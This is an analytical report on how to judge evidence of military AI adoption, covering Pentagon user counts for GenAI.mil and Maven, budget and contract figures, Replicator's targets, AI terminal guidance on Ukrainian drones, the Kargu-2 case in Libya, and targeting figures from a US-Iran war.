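Part of the growth also came from NIPRGPT users moving to GenAI.mil. An Air Force memo obtained by DefenseScoop told them to move their work there or to another approved system. If all 700,000 had moved to GenAI.mil by February, only 400,000 of its 1.1 million users that month would have been new to military chatbots. The true number of newcomers is surely higher, because many NIPRGPT users will have tried it once and not used it again. In December, DefenseScoop also found troops in line units who were experimenting with GenAI.mil and had never used an earlier military model.

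### Maven's users

The series of user counts for Maven Smart System is shorter. Defense Daily's *Maven Adoption Quadruples In Past Year* reports that in May 2025 the head of the agency that managed the system put its users at about 20,000, four times the number a year before, which implies about 5,000 in the spring of 2024. Mazol gave the next two figures, about 50,000 people in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September, as reported by Harper (2026) in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*.

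Mazol linked the latest doubling to the war with Iran. The war probably brought in users, but the counts don't show the growth rate rising. The number of users grew about fourfold a year until January 2026 and a little under threefold a year afterwards, although the later period added more people (50,000 compared with 30,000, each over eight months). These rates are rough because they come from four rounded numbers. None of the speakers is on record saying what counts as a user.

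A hundred thousand people is about 3 percent of the department. For a specialist tool like this, a more useful comparison is with the number of staff who plan operations, handle intelligence or move supplies, but the Pentagon has not published that number.

### Accounts, logins and decisions

Access to military software can be many steps away from its use in decisions, as the Marine Corps's adoption of the Maven Smart System (MSS) shows. In August 2025 the Marine Corps bought a licence for unlimited access to Maven on the military's secret network. According to the order that followed, the licence "provides an MSS account" for everyone in the listed commands who already had access to that network (Marine Corps, 2025). To get an account, Marines still had to register with the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, submit a request, and wait for someone to review it by hand. They then had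 short training videos and unit training, for which the Marine Corps predicted heavy demand. Finally, each command had to work the software into the way it makes decisions by repeatedly connecting data and refining tactics.

On 1 October 2026 the Corps extended the licence to every network on which Maven runs and added the reserves. According to Vincent (2026), in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*, the new message gives personnel "the ability to gain MSS accounts", and an updated implementation plan will follow. In *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, Terrill (2026) accurately describes Maven as "available". By the levels used here, the Corps has fielded Maven to nearly all its commands, but the expansion is not evidence of how many Marines use it.

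The next headline figure could rise without any new users. A Marine cleared for the unclassified, secret and top secret networks might now hold three accounts, so a count of accounts would include that person three times. Some Marines also get accounts through the regional command they serve, and adding the command's list to the Marine Corps list could count them twice.

A login is stronger evidence of use than an account, but people log in to Maven for different reasons. The Marine Corps has made ODIN, an application that runs inside Maven, its official system for routine operational reporting, according to Seapower's *U.S. Marine Corps Announces Full Transition to ODIN Reporting System*. A watch officer who opens ODIN to file the daily report counts as a user, as does a targeting officer who cancels a strike because the software has matched the building to a school. Only the targeting officer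 has used Maven in a decision, and filing a report may involve no AI.

Even people who plan strikes may use AI at only one step. In June Michael said that a specialist group still drew up target lists "independent of AI", and that AI could help choose the best moment to strike a target someone else had selected. To measure use in decisions, an analyst would need to know how many target nominations passed through the software and how often its output changed what people did, but neither number is public.

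### Prompts, agents and hours saved

Activity counts are harder to inflate than user counts, because someone who logs in once and leaves adds one user but almost no activity. That is why the 57 million prompts were useful against Michael's claim. But the average of 44 prompts per user could come from very uneven use. If a tenth of users sent 80 percent of the prompts, those 130,000 people would have averaged about 350 each over more than five months, or three per working day, and everyone else fewer than ten.

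Prompt counts are also a poor guide to value. A clerk who gets three bad answers before a good one sends four prompts for a task that another clerk might finish with one. The count could even fall while adoption held steady, if the Pentagon rationed the platform and people got as much done with fewer prompts. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said in September that he was worried about computing capacity and that the department needed to match models to tasks more carefully.

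Agent counts raise a similar problem. Glassman said in April that staff had built 100,000 agents in about two weeks, and the department reported more than 870,000 agent sessions in May. If a session is one run of an agent, the average agent had run fewer than nine times. Many were probably experiments. In late June CDAO wrote of "hundreds of thousands of AI agents", so either the number of agents had at least doubled in two months or sessions had been counted as agents.

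Claims about time saved have the weakest support. Michael said that a report to Congress that would take 200 hours of staff time now takes five. He gave no measurements and did not say whether the five hours included checking the draft for invented facts. If the same saving applied to all of the roughly 1,400 reports that, according to Rogelberg, the department owed Congress in 2020, it would total 273,000 hours a year, the work of about 140 full-time staff in a department of 3 million. Most of any large gain would have to come from ordinary tasks such as emails and performance reviews, for which nobody has published a before-and-after comparison.

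The Pentagon has not published measures of quality either, such as how often the platform gets facts wrong or how much of a draft remains after editing. Glassman's evidence was a team that told him its AI-assisted report to Congress was, in its own opinion, its best in five years. He also said there wouldn't necessarily be "cold, hard metrics" for all the gains, and compared measuring them to measuring what people gained by moving from typewriters to Microsoft Word. The comparison is fair as far as adoption goes, since offices adopted word processors whether or not anyone measured the benefit, but offices also kept using them. Whether staff will keep using GenAI.mil once their commanders stop pushing it probably depends on how good its answers are.

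### What the question asked

Surveys avoid some of these problems because they can ask people directly what they did in a fixed period, but their results depend on how the questions are worded. For example, the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey asks firms every two weeks whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. It originally asked about AI "in producing goods or services", which leaves out simple tasks like drafting emails. In November 2025 the bureau changed the phrase to "in any business function", according to its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

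According to the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, the share of firms using AI rose from 4.6 percent at the start of 2024 to 10 percent in September 2025 under the old wording, and was 17.3 percent in November under the new wording. At the earlier pace, two months of real growth would have added about half a percentage point, so the new wording accounts for nearly seven points of the jump, more than the rise over the previous twenty months. For this reason, the writer Dror Poleg marks the change as a break in his chart of the series. Over the following half-year the rate stayed between 17 and 20 percent.

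The military figures are ambiguous in the same way. A sergeant who uses GenAI.mil only to draft award citations would answer yes to "Do you use AI in your job?" but no to "Do you use AI to plan or carry out operations?" Michael said that, at this level, he was talking about "the average employee" and not the warfighters in Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East.

The unit matters as much as the wording. In Rogelberg's article, the Pentagon's 43 percent is the share of people who have ever used a tool, while the Census Bureau's 19.5 percent for May 2026 is the share of firms that used AI in the past two weeks. Comparing the two therefore doesn't show that the military is far ahead of business. If the Pentagon filled in the Census form as a single employer, its adoption rate would be 100 percent.

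### Questions for any user figure

1. Is a user a person, an account or a visit? If a person, does someone with accounts on several networks count once?
2. What period does the figure cover: one day, one week, or everything since launch?
3. Did the number come from the system's logs or from an official's impression?
4. What is the denominator, does it include the same groups of people as the count, and how many of them have a reason to use the software?
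5. What tools did people use before, how many users did those have, and did anyone order them to switch?
6. Did commanders tell people to log in, and was use still as high three months later?
7. What did users do with the software, and did its output change a decision?
8. If the figure comes from a survey, what were the exact words of the question, and have they changed?
9. Does the figure fit the others from the same source? Daily users cannot exceed weekly users, weekly users cannot exceed cumulative users, and every active user of a chatbot must send at least one prompt.

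## Reading budgets, contracts and program targets

Although the use of drones and missiles can't be measured by counting logins, the United States publishes detailed records of what it pays for them. But the same money can appear in published figures several times before it buys anything, and reporters may call it spending each time. Public figures for Maven range from about $1 million to more than $9 billion, though most are accurate.

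### From strategy to upkeep

| Step | What has happened | Highest adoption level it supports alone |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy document | Leaders have set a goal | Announced, if it names a system and a force |
| Request | The president has asked Congress for money | Announced |
| Appropriation | Congress has made the money available | Announced |
| Contract award | The government has agreed terms with a company, up to a ceiling | Announced, or trialled if a finished prototype came first |
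| Obligation | The government has legally committed money to an order | The same as for the contract |
| Delivery | Units have the system | Fielded |
| Upkeep | The organisation that uses the system pays every year to keep it running | Routinely used, if the users chose to renew it |

The steps can be years apart. In September 2026 the Army ordered eight Titan ground stations from Palantir and Anduril for $192 million, or about $24 million each, to arrive over 18 months, according to Lawrence (2026), in *Army's TITAN platform moving into production phase with $192M delivery award*. The last may not reach a unit until early 2028. Software also takes time, because it needs an official authority to operate before it can run on a military network. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said the whole path from a call for proposals to that authority "could be 18 months", according to Defense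 One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026).

No step in the table proves the top level, which requires a force to have reorganised around the system. The closest evidence in a budget would be an end to funding for whatever the system replaced. Stanley said that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data. If so, funding for their upkeep should shrink or disappear in later budgets, and an analyst who can identify those systems can check whether it does.

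### Money for building and money for running

Congress gives the Pentagon money in categories. Research and development money pays for design and testing, and procurement money buys equipment. Operations and maintenance money pays for fuel, spare parts, training and other running costs, and the Pentagon usually has to commit it within a year.

Operations money is better evidence of routine use than research money, because a command that renews a software licence from its operating budget has less left for fuel and spare parts, and it faces the same choice the following year. Research money can fund a project for a decade without any unit wanting the result. A tool that six commands buy for a combined $2 million a year, and that five of them renew, is probably closer to routine use than one that receives $10 million a year for development.

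Systems funded with research money may already be in use, especially software. US Cyber Command runs operations every day, yet about $1.7 billion of the roughly $2.1 billion it requested for fiscal 2027 is research money and only $303.7 million is for operations and maintenance, according to MeriTalk. Programmers keep changing software while people use it, and since fiscal 2021 Congress has let some software programs fund both development and upkeep from a single research account. Operations money can mislead too, because a headquarters can renew licences for software that nobody uses.

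Central purchasing is also weakening this evidence. Stanley wants the Pentagon to pay for licences instead of owning software, and in 2025 the Army merged 75 Palantir contracts into one agreement worth up to $10 billion over ten years (Jamison 2026, *Pentagon Memo Directs $244M Funding to Palantir Through 2027*). Merging them cuts out resellers' fees, but the separate contracts gave outsiders some idea of which offices had chosen the software and which had renewed it. When a service buys access for everyone, as the Marine Corps did with Maven, a unit's account is no longer evidence that the unit wanted the software. The Corps did not answer Vincent's question about what the expanded licence cost.

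### What the Pentagon spends on Maven

Maven's main contract began in May 2024 with a potential value of $480 million over five years and a first order of $153 million, according to Defense Daily's *CDAO Awards Palantir Production Contract For Maven Smart System*. A year later the Pentagon added $795 million, as Defense Daily reported in *Amid Soaring Demand, Palantir Gets $795 Million Boost For Maven Smart System* (2025). The contract's ceiling, the most the government may spend under it, is therefore $1.275 billion through May 2029.

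In January 2026 the Army Sustainment Command gave Palantir a one-year delivery order for Maven Smart System worth up to $3,220,374, without competition, according to the contract database HigherGov (2026). By early May the government had obligated about $1.1 million of it. Such gaps between a contract's maximum value and the money obligated are ordinary. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's *Contract Announcements* lists a 2024 contract, unrelated to Maven, with a total value of $65.4 million and an initial obligation of $3.16 million. That contract includes four further years, each of which the agency can decline.

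The largest sums are requests. For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon asked for a combined $2.3 billion for Maven Smart System and the Joint Fires Network, which CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes as a complementary platform for managing battles. More than $1.5 billion was to expand access to Maven, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026). The budget line that contains Maven, Mission Command Applications, had more than $103 million planned for fiscal 2025 and more than $240 million for 2026. The 2027 request was over $2 billion, with more than $1.9 billion planned for each of the next four years, DefenseScoop (2026) reported.

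| Amount | What it measures | Period |
|---|---|---|
| $1.1 million | Obligated on one Army order | January to May 2026 |
| $3.2 million | The most that order can cost | One year from January 2026 |
| $28 million | NGA contract for its own analysts' access, reported by MeriTalk (2025) | Awarded in 2025 |
| $153 million | First order under the main contract | Awarded in 2024 |
| $240 million | Plan for the budget line that includes Maven | Fiscal 2026 |
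| $1.275 billion | Ceiling of the main contract | 2024 to 2029 |
| $1.5 billion | Request to expand access to Maven | Fiscal 2027 |
| $2.3 billion | Request for Maven and the Joint Fires Network | Fiscal 2027 |
| $9.6 billion | Request and later plans for the budget line | Fiscal 2027 to 2031 |

The last amount is nearly 9,000 times the first. The $240 million line is the best starting point for estimating what the Pentagon spent on Maven in fiscal 2026. Spreading the contract ceiling evenly over five years gives a similar figure, $255 million a year, but the match is partly luck, since the line also covers other software and agencies don't have to spend up to a ceiling. Some Maven money, such as the NGA contract, is also outside that line. A range of $200 million to $300 million is reasonable, and quoting the $2.3 billion request as current spending would overstate it about tenfold.

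*Pentagon seeks $2.3 billion for Maven AI battlefield system*, a news item reposted on isstracker.pl, makes two mistakes. It spreads the $2.3 billion over five years, although the yearly figures show that the Pentagon wanted it for one year. It also describes Maven work as "funded at nearly $1.3 billion through 2029", which treats a contract ceiling as funding. A reader would conclude that Maven's funding was set to rise by about three quarters, when the budget line was set to grow more than eightfold.

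Palantir's total income from the Pentagon is not a substitute for Maven's budget line. In August 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg told officials to find up to $244 million for the company's services through March 2027, according to a draft memo that Jamison describes. The draft does not specify which programs the money is for, so the amount's closeness to the 2026 figure for Maven's budget line does not show that the money is for Maven.

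Even a correct spending figure is a weak guide to how many people use a tool. *Generative AI Adoption in the US Military*, from the Wharton School's Mack Institute, notes that a $5 million tool may support one team while another at the same price could serve several branches. Cheap technology can also spread widely while adding little to a budget. The $3.2 million in the Army order would buy more than 10,000 of the $300 guidance modules that The Fourth Law supplies to Ukraine, so anyone ranking technologies by spending would underestimate the use of onboard autonomy.

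### The headline totals

The fiscal 2026 request was the first to give autonomy its own total, $13.4 billion. Pentagon officials said in June 2025 that $9.4 billion of this was for uncrewed and remotely operated aircraft, $1.7 billion for surface vessels, about $0.7 billion for underwater systems and $0.2 billion for ground vehicles. Software to connect the systems accounted for $1.2 billion, and AI and automation for another $0.2 billion. Vehicles made up about 90 percent of the total. Most of them would exist without AI, and a remotely piloted drone needs an airframe, an engine and a radio anyway. Some of the vehicle money pays for onboard software, but the amount for AI was probably much nearer $1.4 billion than $13.4 billion.

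The Pentagon reached its $13.4 billion total for autonomy by adding up pieces of many programs. Congress appropriates money by account and program, so it did not vote on that total. To find out how much Congress enacted, an analyst has to trace each piece into the tables that accompany the appropriations act and add up the enacted amounts. Without that check, a headline that Congress "approved $13.4 billion for autonomy" would be unsupported.

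The total for fiscal 2027 is $58.5 billion, but it covers AI and joint command and control, a different category. The law firm Greenberg Traurig lists its main parts. The largest is $46 billion, meant to last several years, for a "sovereign AI arsenal", which mostly means computing infrastructure. Another $6.8 billion is for putting AI into platforms, systems and workflows, and $2.3 billion is requested for Maven and the Joint Fires Network. That leaves $3.4 billion for everything else.

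The $46 billion also depends on Congress passing a separate law, outside the annual appropriations bills. It is part of the $350 billion that the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) classes as mandatory in the Pentagon's $1.45 trillion request. Harper reported that on 22 September, nine days before the fiscal year began, James Mazol, the deputy undersecretary, said the proposal was still "up before the Hill". Without that law, the total would fall to $12.5 billion.

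The 2027 headline total is more than four times the 2026 total, but comparing them is a poor way to measure growth in AI spending because the 2026 total is mostly drones and the 2027 total is mostly data centres. Unlike the drones, the data centres would have little purpose without AI. But they are capacity for future use, so even if Congress pays for all of them, they will be weak evidence of how many units use AI in 2027.

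### What program-of-record status changes

On 9 March 2026 Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make Maven Smart System a program of record by the end of fiscal 2026, on 30 September. The main advantage of that status is funding, because a program with its own approved budget line can plan several years ahead, while an experiment needs new funding each year. Feinberg wrote that the change would also bring rigorous testing standards and clear accountability, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition*. His memo included almost two dozen tasks, such as moving the system's administration from NGA to the Pentagon's AI office and moving all its contracts to the Army's agreement with Palantir.

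Becoming a program of record doesn't by itself add users, and it can happen long after a system is in use. The military was already using Maven in every combatant command, the headquarters that run US operations by region or function, when Bloomberg Government reported on the memo in *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). An analyst who had waited for a program of record before rating Maven as fielded would have been years late. It is as easy to make the opposite mistake and assume that a program of record has been fielded. The Army's Future Combat Systems was a program of record until its cancellation in 2009.

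The status does not guarantee the money either. When Congress misses its budget deadline, it usually keeps programs near the previous year's funding level and bars new ones from starting. That would keep Maven's funding close to $240 million, whatever the Pentagon had requested.

The label "program of record" can apply to only part of a system. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency made its part of Maven, the imagery-analysis software, a program of record on 7 November 2023, according to Defense Daily's *Project Maven Transitions to Program of Record* (2023). A year earlier, an official had said that Congress was holding up Maven's transition, as Demarest (2022) reported in *Pentagon's Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says*. An analyst who logs every headline about Maven becoming a program would count the same step more than once.

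### Whether Maven met its deadline

No public document confirms that Maven completed the transition. In early August a Pentagon official told DefenseScoop that the department was "continuing to evaluate programmatic options", which is odd wording for a decision due in eight weeks. On 22 September, Mazol and Stanley praised Maven at a conference and gave new figures for its use, but in Harper's account neither said the transition was complete.

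In October, Prior (2026) told investors in *Palantir Technologies (NASDAQ: PLTR) Maven Smart System Status* that the department "has designated" Maven a program of record. He gave no date or document, and he may have treated the March order as if it had already been carried out. In late November, Vincent still referred only to the directive. Pentagon spokespeople would not tell her who was running the program. An anonymous source said it was no longer Colonel Molly Solsbury, whose appointment as director had become public in August.

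The Pentagon's silence is weaker evidence here than it would be for most programs, because it has often declined to discuss Maven, citing operational security. Feinberg had also allowed officials to adjust the schedule if a task threatened to disrupt the system's users, so a late finish might not break his order. The formal designation may well have happened, but the full list of tasks probably wasn't finished by 30 September. A record of forecasts should leave the result open until a budget document or an official settles it.

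### Replicator

Replicator is easier to score because its August 2025 deadline has passed and its target was a quantity. Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy defence secretary, presented Replicator as a way to offset China's advantage in numbers.

Replicator's target of "multiple thousands" of systems could mean 2,000 or 9,000, and the Pentagon did not publish a running count that outsiders could check. Hicks said in May 2024 that deliveries to troops had begun, which was good evidence that the program was real but not that it would reach its target. Deliveries only reached the hundreds, so Replicator fell short by more than half even if the target was 2,000.

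The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that some of the systems were unreliable and others were too expensive or too slow to build in large numbers. The Pentagon had also struggled to find software that could control many drones from different manufacturers at once. By then it had moved the work from the Defense Innovation Unit, its office for buying commercial technology, to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group under Special Operations Command.

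Success would have shown less about AI use than the word "autonomous" implied. One of the first systems chosen, the Switchblade 600, is a loitering munition whose operator picks the target on a screen. Thousands of them in storage would have counted as fielded weapons, though each has only modest onboard autonomy.

American forces may still get large numbers of drones despite the miss. The Pentagon has since planned to buy hundreds of thousands of small attack drones, and in October 2026 it had a new team for buying them, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Bonnie Evangelista to lead drone buying on Pentagon's new DRPM-UxS team*. Vincent (2026) also reported, in *Travis Metz to lead DIU as Owen West takes 'leave of absence'*, that the head of the Defense Innovation Unit took leave that month to help steer another new effort, AutoWarCom. New offices tend to set new targets with later dates, and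 people stop discussing the old ones. An analyst should save the original wording of each promise and judge it by its own deadline, even if a later effort delivers the drones.

### A program without a yardstick

Replicator at least had a numerical target against which it could be judged. Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, or CJADC2, is the Pentagon's much larger plan to link the sensors, weapons and commanders of every service, and Maven is now a central part of it. In April 2025 GAO found that the Pentagon had no framework to guide the effort and had yet to specify concrete goals and track progress toward them, according to CSIS. GAO also found that the services were duplicating one another's work and knew too little about what the others had learned from their experiments.

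Without defined goals, officials can report progress every year and nobody can show that they are wrong. Spending then tends to stand in for results because it is the only thing measured. The fiscal 2027 request multiplies the funding for Maven's budget line, but the Pentagon's justification for the increase is better evidence of adoption than the amount. Officials wrote that the money would take joint command and control from "fragmented deployments" to a tool that works across the whole force. Officials requesting money have a reason to stress what is missing, but the department also likes to advertise Maven. Their wording supports rating Maven as fielded across the combatant commands and routinely used in some of them, and it is hard to reconcile with any claim that the joint force already depends on it.

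## Reading evidence from the battlefield

Unlike budgets and user counts, combat reports can show whether AI contributed to a fight. But they are easy to misread, because people describing a battle seldom separate what the software did from what the pilot, the aircraft and the explosives did. An analyst reading such a report should ask whether AI was present, in what share of cases, and whether it changed the result.

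A video of a drone hitting a truck after losing its radio link is decent evidence that software steered the drone. It doesn't show how many of the week's other strikes worked the same way, which depends on the total number of launches. It also doesn't show that the software made the difference, since the truck may have been parked in the open where any pilot could have hit it. Testing that would require comparing similar drones on similar missions without the software.

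### What AI guidance does on a Ukrainian drone

Most drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers by watching live video from the nose camera. Ukrainian officials credit drones with most of the damage to Russian forces, but their figures measure different things. *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, the former defence minister, put drones' share of battlefield strikes at over 95 percent. *Results of Ukraine’s Defense Industry in 2025*, from Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council (2026), attributes 60 percent of Russian losses to FPV drones alone. Both figures include hits by drones that a pilot steered by hand, so neither measures the use of AI.

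On a drone with AI guidance, the pilot still flies to the area and finds the target. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025) describes a demonstration by The Fourth Law, a startup that makes guidance modules. When a truck appeared on the video feed, the pilot flipped a switch and a red square closed around it. One algorithm then tracked the truck while another flew the drone, and a neural network kept refining the truck's outline. The software takes over for about the last 500 metres, according to DroneXL (2026).

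That distance matters because Russian troops protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that cut radio links within 200 to 300 metres. A drone that has locked on from 500 metres no longer needs its pilot when it enters the jammed zone. Guidance doesn't help a drone that loses its link several kilometres out, before anyone has chosen a target. Some systems therefore add a cruise control, which needs no trained model, to hold height, speed and direction until the drone is clear of the jamming.

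### The 70 to 80 percent estimate

The best-known evidence that guidance changes results is a CSIS estimate that it raises the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. The study, by Kateryna Bondar, drew on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officers and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. Several interviewees from different organisations agreed with the figures. Their agreement is some evidence, but some of them worked for companies in the industry, and people in a small industry may all have heard the same number. The study describes no trial in which the same pilots flew drones with and without guidance against the same kind of target.

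The figures are also only loosely consistent. CSIS summarises the gain as three to four times, which is right only if unguided drones succeed 20 percent of the time. If they succeed 10 percent of the time, the gain is seven or eight times. Elsewhere the study puts highly skilled pilots' success rate without guidance at 30 to 50 percent, which implies a gain of 1.4 to 2.7 times. A force will therefore gain less than three to four times if it gives its guidance modules to its best pilots, and may gain more if it gives them to beginners.

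It is also unclear whether the percentages cover all launches or only the drones that locked on. If they cover all launches, at least 70 percent of guided drones must have got close enough to lock on, but DroneXL, citing the New York Times, reports that jamming brings down roughly 90 percent of Ukrainian FPV drones before they reach their targets. If they cover only the drones that locked on, they leave out every drone lost on the way, which makes the comparison with unguided drones unfair.

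Reaching a target is also different from destroying it. Operators told CSIS that guided drones land within a "reasonable" radius, so one will probably hit a tank but not necessarily at its weak point. That qualification tends to disappear as people repeat the estimate. The Decoder calls the percentages "hit rates". Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* (2025) puts under its headline the study's line that units need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. This is probably the same estimate in another form rather than a second finding, because a success rate of 11 to 13 percent implies eight or nine drones per target.

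Reports of mass production by The Fourth Law and the drone maker Vyriy put the improvement at two to four times, according to *Ukraine's Pursuit of Drone Autonomy* from Ukraine's Arms Monitor. Sellers have little reason to understate it, so two to four times is a safer working figure than the fivefold jump from 15 to 75 percent.

### What share of drones carry it

| Year | AI-equipped drones | All drones | Share |
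|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10,000 AI-enhanced drones on order | Nearly 2 million drones | 0.5% |
| 2025 | 33,000 guidance modules from one supplier | 3 million FPV drones | 1.1% |
| 2026 | No published figure | More than 7 million planned | Unknown |

The 2024 figures come from CSIS. The 2025 number of guidance modules comes from Militarnyi's *Ukraine to Receive 33,000 AI-Based Guidance Modules for Drones*, which reports that the US-German firm Auterion promised to deliver them by the end of the year. The 2025 total comes from ArmyInform's *By the end of this year, the Armed Forces of Ukraine will* (2025), which quotes the defence minister on drones supplied to the armed forces. Ukraine's Arms Monitor puts the number of drones produced at over 4 million, and using that figure instead lowers the share to 0.8 percent. Three million FPV drones a year is about 8,200 a day, so 33,000 modules would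 equip about four days' supply.

The true share of drones with guidance in 2025 must be higher than 1.1 percent if Auterion kept its promise, because other suppliers were also delivering. The number of successful strikes gives a rough upper limit. Ukrainian drones made 819,737 successful strikes in 2025, all confirmed by video, according to Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores*. That is 27 strikes for every 100 FPV drones supplied. If unguided drones succeeded 15 percent of the time and guided ones 75 percent, about a fifth of the drones would have needed guidance to reach that total. But the strike count includes bomber drones, which can be reused, and some of the other drones had another way to beat jamming. The share was therefore probably between 1 and 20 percent, and more likely in the lower half.

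The other way to beat jamming is to send a drone's video and commands through a fibre-optic cable that it unrolls as it flies, which leaves no radio signal to jam. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that fibre-optic drones now make up 70 percent of those Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about 20 percent. A unit that has mostly switched to them has much less reason to pay for AI guidance, though the software could still help with moving targets. Vitaliy Goncharuk, who used to chair Ukraine's government committee on AI, told Euromaidan Press that fibre optics had proved far more effective than AI targeting. Forecasts of onboard autonomy based on the growth of jamming should allow for this cheaper alternative.

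### Everywhere, or not widely employed

Informed people disagree about how common AI-guided drones are. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reports that the "widespread adoption" of AI guidance largely solves the jamming problem, first on FPV drones in 2025 and then, from the spring of 2026, on fixed-wing drones that attack supply convoys up to 150 miles behind the front. Three months earlier, a drone developer for the National Guard with the call sign Walrus said that both sides had the capability but that it was "not widely employed", according to Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*. A soldier called Bison told Ukraine's Arms Monitor, probably in late 2025, that his side had not seen such systems in widespread practical use. He added that a gust of wind near the ground can push a guided drone off course, and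 that the drone cannot decide to make a second pass.

Some of the disagreement is about timing, and some probably arises because people have different drones in mind. Axe puts production of the longer-range drones at tens of thousands a year. If Ukraine built 50,000 of them in 2026, all with AI guidance, they would make up only 0.7 percent of the 7 million drones it plans to make. Russian drivers on the supply roads would be right to think that AI drones were everywhere, and an FPV pilot who had never flown one would also be right to call them rare. Ukrainian units also receive this equipment unevenly, so soldiers in neighbouring brigades can honestly give opposite answers.

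*Smart weapons*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, counts more than 70 AI systems in use and more than 200 companies producing AI-enabled drones, and sets a goal of putting AI on every frontline drone. These are counts of products and suppliers, and 70 systems could equip a few thousand drones or a few million. Yaroslav Azhniuk, founder of The Fourth Law, told Ukraine's Arms Monitor that most frontline drones would have similar autonomy within six to nine months, a period that had probably ended by the summer of 2026. Nobody has published the share of drones that would show whether he was right.

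Coverage of interceptor drones, which ram or blow up other drones, shows that "at scale" can suggest far more use than the reported count supports. JL (2026) introduces a New York Times report by saying that Ukraine is deploying autonomous systems at scale. The report gives "dozens" of AI-assisted strikes on Shahed-type attack drones since the previous November. In March 2026, interceptors shot down a record 33,000 Russian drones of all types, according to UNN's *The Ministry of Defense stated that the military has already received twice*. Even if "dozens" meant 99, that would be 0.3 percent of the month's total, although many of the 33,000 drones were smaller than Shaheds.

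Wreckage provides evidence that doesn't depend on what officials say. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* identifies 705 AI-relevant components in Russian uncrewed systems, including processors, memory and sensors. A powerful processor is good evidence that a drone could run a trained model, but a memory chip or camera is much weaker evidence because ordinary drones need both. Investigators also tend to take apart unusual finds, so AI hardware is probably more common in examined wrecks than in the fleet.

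### The Kargu-2 in Libya

People can come to treat an ambiguous passage as a milestone. In March 2021 a United Nations panel of experts monitoring the arms embargo on Libya described fighting there in 2020, in which forces loyal to the government in Tripoli drove back those of the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that Haftar's retreating troops and convoys were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by armed drones or by lethal autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, a small loitering munition made by the Turkish company STM. It added that the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to their operator.

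In late May *New Scientist* reported that drones might have attacked people autonomously for the first time. Other outlets soon dropped the "might" and reported the first killing by an autonomous robot. In the panel's account, "or" leaves open whether a Kargu-2 or an ordinary armed drone made any given attack, and "remotely" suggests a human operator. The panel described what the weapon was programmed to do, but did not say that a Kargu-2 had chosen its own target in this fighting or killed anybody.

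STM's chief executive replied that the drone could not select a target and attack unless an operator pressed the button. He had an obvious reason to say so, and the company had earlier had a reason to advertise the drone's machine learning, so neither statement settles what happened in Libya. The evidence suggests that the Kargu-2 was probably there and may have had an autonomous mode, but it doesn't support an estimate of the drone's share of attacks or its effect. That places it at "trialled" at most on the adoption scale. Five years later, more than a dozen developers, soldiers and analysts interviewed by Euromaidan Press agreed that no weapon yet combined the abilities to navigate, find, select and strike without a pilot.

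### Targets and strikes in the Iran war

The 2026 war between the United States and Iran supplied the most quoted numbers for AI in targeting, but sources describe what was counted differently. According to CSIS, US forces used Maven Smart System to help "strike" more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that Central Command used Claude through Maven to "generate and prioritize" roughly 1,000 targets in the same period. A generated target is an entry on a list, which an officer may reject or postpone. Kane and Chaudhry also count 13,000 "strikes" over 38 days, while Harper reported that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, spoke of 13,000 "targets". The two numbers match exactly only if there was one strike per target.

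The war averaged about 340 targets a day, or about 324 without the first day. Even 340 is only about 7 percent of the 5,000 a day that staff could reportedly process with Claude, and about a third of the 1,000 they could process before Claude arrived. If these figures are right, image recognition alone would have kept up on an average day, and only the opening day reached its limit. After that, aircraft, bombs, the supply of worthwhile targets and the time people need to check them presumably limited the rate. Claude may still have helped by finding targets sooner or freeing staff for other work, which a daily total can't show.

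The capacity figures are thinly sourced. CSIS attributes the claim of a fivefold gain from language models to one anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, whom the journalist Katrina Manson interviewed for her book *Project Maven*. Steckler also cites an official at that agency, probably the same one. Kane and Chaudhry attribute the 5,000 figure to "Project Maven", which may mean the book. All three publications therefore appear to rely on one person, who worked for an agency that ran part of the program.

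The gain also depends on the starting point. CSIS describes the first day as a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven Smart System. Kane and Chaudhry say the tempo was more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which would put the 2003 rate at under 500 a day, without Maven. Both comparisons can be true if the tenfold figure describes one team's processing and the 2003 figure describes a whole air campaign with a very large staff. CSIS reports that in exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, matched the performance of a 2003 cell that had more than 2,000. An exercise is easier than a war, but even a tenth of that reduction in staff would matter.

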